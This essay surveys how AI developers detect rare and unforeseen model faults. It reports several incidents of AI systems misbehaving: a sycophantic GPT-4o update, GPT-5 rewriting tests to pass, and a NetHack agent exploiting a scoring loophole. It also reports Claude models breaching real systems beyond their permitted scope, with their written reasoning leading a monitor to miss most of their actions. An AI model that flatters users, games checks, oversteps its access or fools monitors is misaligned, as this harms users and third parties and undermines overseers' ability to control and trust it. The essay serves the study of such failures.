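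An automated search may show developers that a rare behaviour exists but still mislead them about the form it usually takes. *PosteriorBench* (Xun, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) generated 50 million answers to each of 20 prompts from a model with 0.8 billion parameters. It picked out answers with features that a simple text search can detect, such as swearing, and tested ways of producing more answers like them. Adding instructions to the prompt took little computation, but the resulting answers were a poor match for those the model gave on its own. Training on genuine examples worked better but required finding them first, which takes about 100,000 runs per example for the rarest behaviours. No method was accurate without requiring a lot of computation.

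### Reviewing real conversations

OpenAI has also used AI reviewers to find unknown problems after release. In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had them look for ChatGPT conversations in which the user's mood worsened, then determine whether ChatGPT had done something wrong. These conversations were about twice as likely to contain violations of the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for its models' behaviour.

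When a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete certain data, ChatGPT wrote code that deleted entire rows. In another case, ChatGPT ended eight consecutive messages with the same offer instead of doing the task. Each of those messages was harmless by itself, so a verifier that checked one answer at a time would have missed the problem.

Unlike WeirdChat's search, this method uses prompts from real users, and the reviewers don't need a list of faults to look for. But it finds a fault only after users have experienced it, and it skips conversations where the user stays happy.

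Sheahan also tested the reviewers on conversations that human experts had labelled. GPT-5 detected problems better than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and o3 did better than o1, which is older still. Sheahan concludes that o1 was not capable enough for this work. One verifier may therefore be able to detect faults that another cannot. OpenAI has not published the models' sizes, so the test compares their learned skill, not their size.

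*Hodoscope* (2026) describes another method that doesn't require a list of faults. The method compares an AI agent's actions in two settings and highlights the kinds of action that are more common in one. The researchers gave GPT-5 programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating, and compared its actions with those on ordinary tasks. The method picked out several ways of cheating, such as rewriting the tests. An earlier team had already found these by reading the records.

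### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

User dissatisfaction is a poor guide to faults that users like. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI adjusted the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

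OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company had tested the update. Results were generally good on automated tests of mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Safety tests mostly covered harm by malicious users, as well as answers on high-stakes subjects such as suicide. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it. Expert testers also talked to the model, and some reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

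None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the Model Spec explicitly discourages it. OpenAI went ahead with the release because the results from users were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

Nobody had checked for this behaviour, although it was common enough for OpenAI to recognise it within days, and some testers had sensed a problem just by talking to the model. A larger user trial probably wouldn't have helped, because people often give flattering answers good ratings. OpenAI believes that adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training contributed to the fault. The trial relied partly on the same kind of rating, so it was badly suited to detecting the fault.

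OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, may have combined to cause the model's sycophancy. That combined effect might have been hard to predict, but the testers had the finished model and could have checked it for sycophancy directly.

### Claude models that entered real systems

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The incidents happened during security exercises, not in public use, and one of the models was for internal research only. In each exercise, the model had to break into a practice machine and find a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. The models treated real systems as part of the exercise, in some cases because they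 had concluded that the internet they could see was simulated.

Anthropic reported three of the incidents on 30 July, after reviewing 141,006 runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. It found the fourth in August, in records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million records and found no other incident as serious.

The first three incidents involved six runs, or about one in every 23,500 that Anthropic had reviewed. A test of moderate size would probably have missed behaviour this rare. A random sample of 10,000 of those runs would have included none of the six about 64% of the time.

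The behaviour was much more common in simulated exercises that Anthropic designed so that the model could solve them only by going outside the permitted area. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident, took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. These figures are probably higher than a fixed exercise would give, because an automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour. In these exercises, the models that took harmful actions also correctly believed that at least part of the situation was fake.

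Before the incidents, Anthropic had never run a test in which a security exercise gave mixed signs of being real and had no permitted solution. It does not consider the behaviour a new kind of misalignment, because its earlier reports had described milder forms of both main faults, which were pursuing a task despite the risk of harm and interpreting evidence in whatever way justified continuing. The incidents therefore belong mainly with the cases in which nobody looked, although this judgement relies on hindsight. Anthropic knew which conditions to recreate because the incidents had already happened, and it could have tested countless others instead.

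One earlier warning was too weak for the tests to confirm. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with extra tasks that rewarded it for accepting that a task was impossible. The version without this training did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version more useful, so Anthropic released it. The company now thinks leaving out the extra training was a mistake.

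Anthropic's first explanation was also too generous. In July, it described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had regularly written that they were in a simulation. When it later reran parts of the Mythos 5 incident with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. What a model writes about its beliefs can therefore mislead investigators.

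A model's written reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor. A monitor based on Claude Opus 4.8 flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the written reasoning led it to classify the activity as allowed. The same monitor flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed, so its size can't explain the difference. Anthropic's filters against cyberattacks were switched off, as is standard in such exercises. They would have blocked all three of the incidents Anthropic studied in depth, without anyone needing to foresee the attacks.

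This kind of behaviour also occurred without a configuration mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate incident that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August. The institute's testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions.

### Twenty-six accounts of surprising AI

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the people working on them. Researchers provided 16 of these first-hand for the collection, and the rest came from interviews and publications. It mostly leaves out tests staged to find out whether a model would manipulate or threaten people.

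In one account, an agent playing the dungeon game NetHack had to find a character called the Oracle several levels down. It succeeded in 40% of games, far more than its developers expected. They discovered that it was staying on the first level and eating a mould that causes hallucinations. The hallucinations made monsters change their appearance at random, and the scoring program counted any neighbouring monster that looked like the Oracle as the Oracle. Earlier algorithms had not found this loophole, so tests with weaker agents had not revealed it.

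In another account, a program that controlled the plasma in an experimental fusion reactor used magnetic coils intended for a different purpose. This kept the plasma stable but strained the machine so much that the physicists asked the developers not to use the method again. Engineers knew to avoid those coils, but nobody had included this rule in the program's instructions.

In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to design experiments with entangled photons, particles of light with linked properties. He thought the equipment available to it could produce entanglement in at most nine dimensions, but the program found a way to produce ten. After several days of discussion, he discovered that the program had used an idea from a famous experiment in the early 1990s, so a physicist who knew that experiment might have been less surprised.

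Krenn's program began by combining laboratory components at random and kept the combinations that worked. It had tried far more designs than he could work through by hand, so computing time explains his surprise better than description length does. His surprise did not depend on the program containing more information than his brain.

Dharna and colleagues conclude that unexpected behaviour is commonplace in modern AI. That may be true, but a collection of anecdotes can't establish a rate without a count of the projects they came from. The 26 surprises would be a rate of 2.6% if they came from 1,000 projects, but 0.0026% if they came from a million. Researchers are also more likely to remember and share surprising results than expected ones.

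Companies' disclosures have a similar problem. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026), OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September. All six came from training or evaluation, and the number depends on what OpenAI noticed and chose to report. Anthropic's search at least covered a known number of records, 481 million, but it could count only the incidents it detected.

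### What a surprise can prove

When a released system behaves in a way nobody foresaw, the people and programs checking it missed something. To prove that they were bound to miss it, one would have to show that every verifier of the same capacity, given the same information, would have missed it too. No number of incidents can show this, though a mathematical proof sometimes can. The diagonal construction does so for a target designed to defy a particular predictor, but neither the sycophancy update nor the security incidents involved such a target.

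Experiments can at least test whether a particular verifier could have foreseen a behaviour. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) includes a test in which an AI judge reads a set of training data and commits to predictions about its effects. The judge is then told which behaviour it should have predicted and scores how surprising that behaviour was. If it missed the behaviour completely, it must decide whether the data contained only weak evidence or strong evidence that it overlooked.

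If the judge records its predictions before it sees the answer, hindsight can't be mistaken for foresight. But a judge that missed a clue may still not recognise it after seeing the answer. Its failure is also evidence only about that judge, since another of the same size might have succeeded.

The record of surprises also can't show that a verifier could recognise every behaviour, because it contains only behaviour that somebody eventually noticed. Any faults that no available verifier could recognise, even after they had caused harm, would not appear in any catalogue or incident report.
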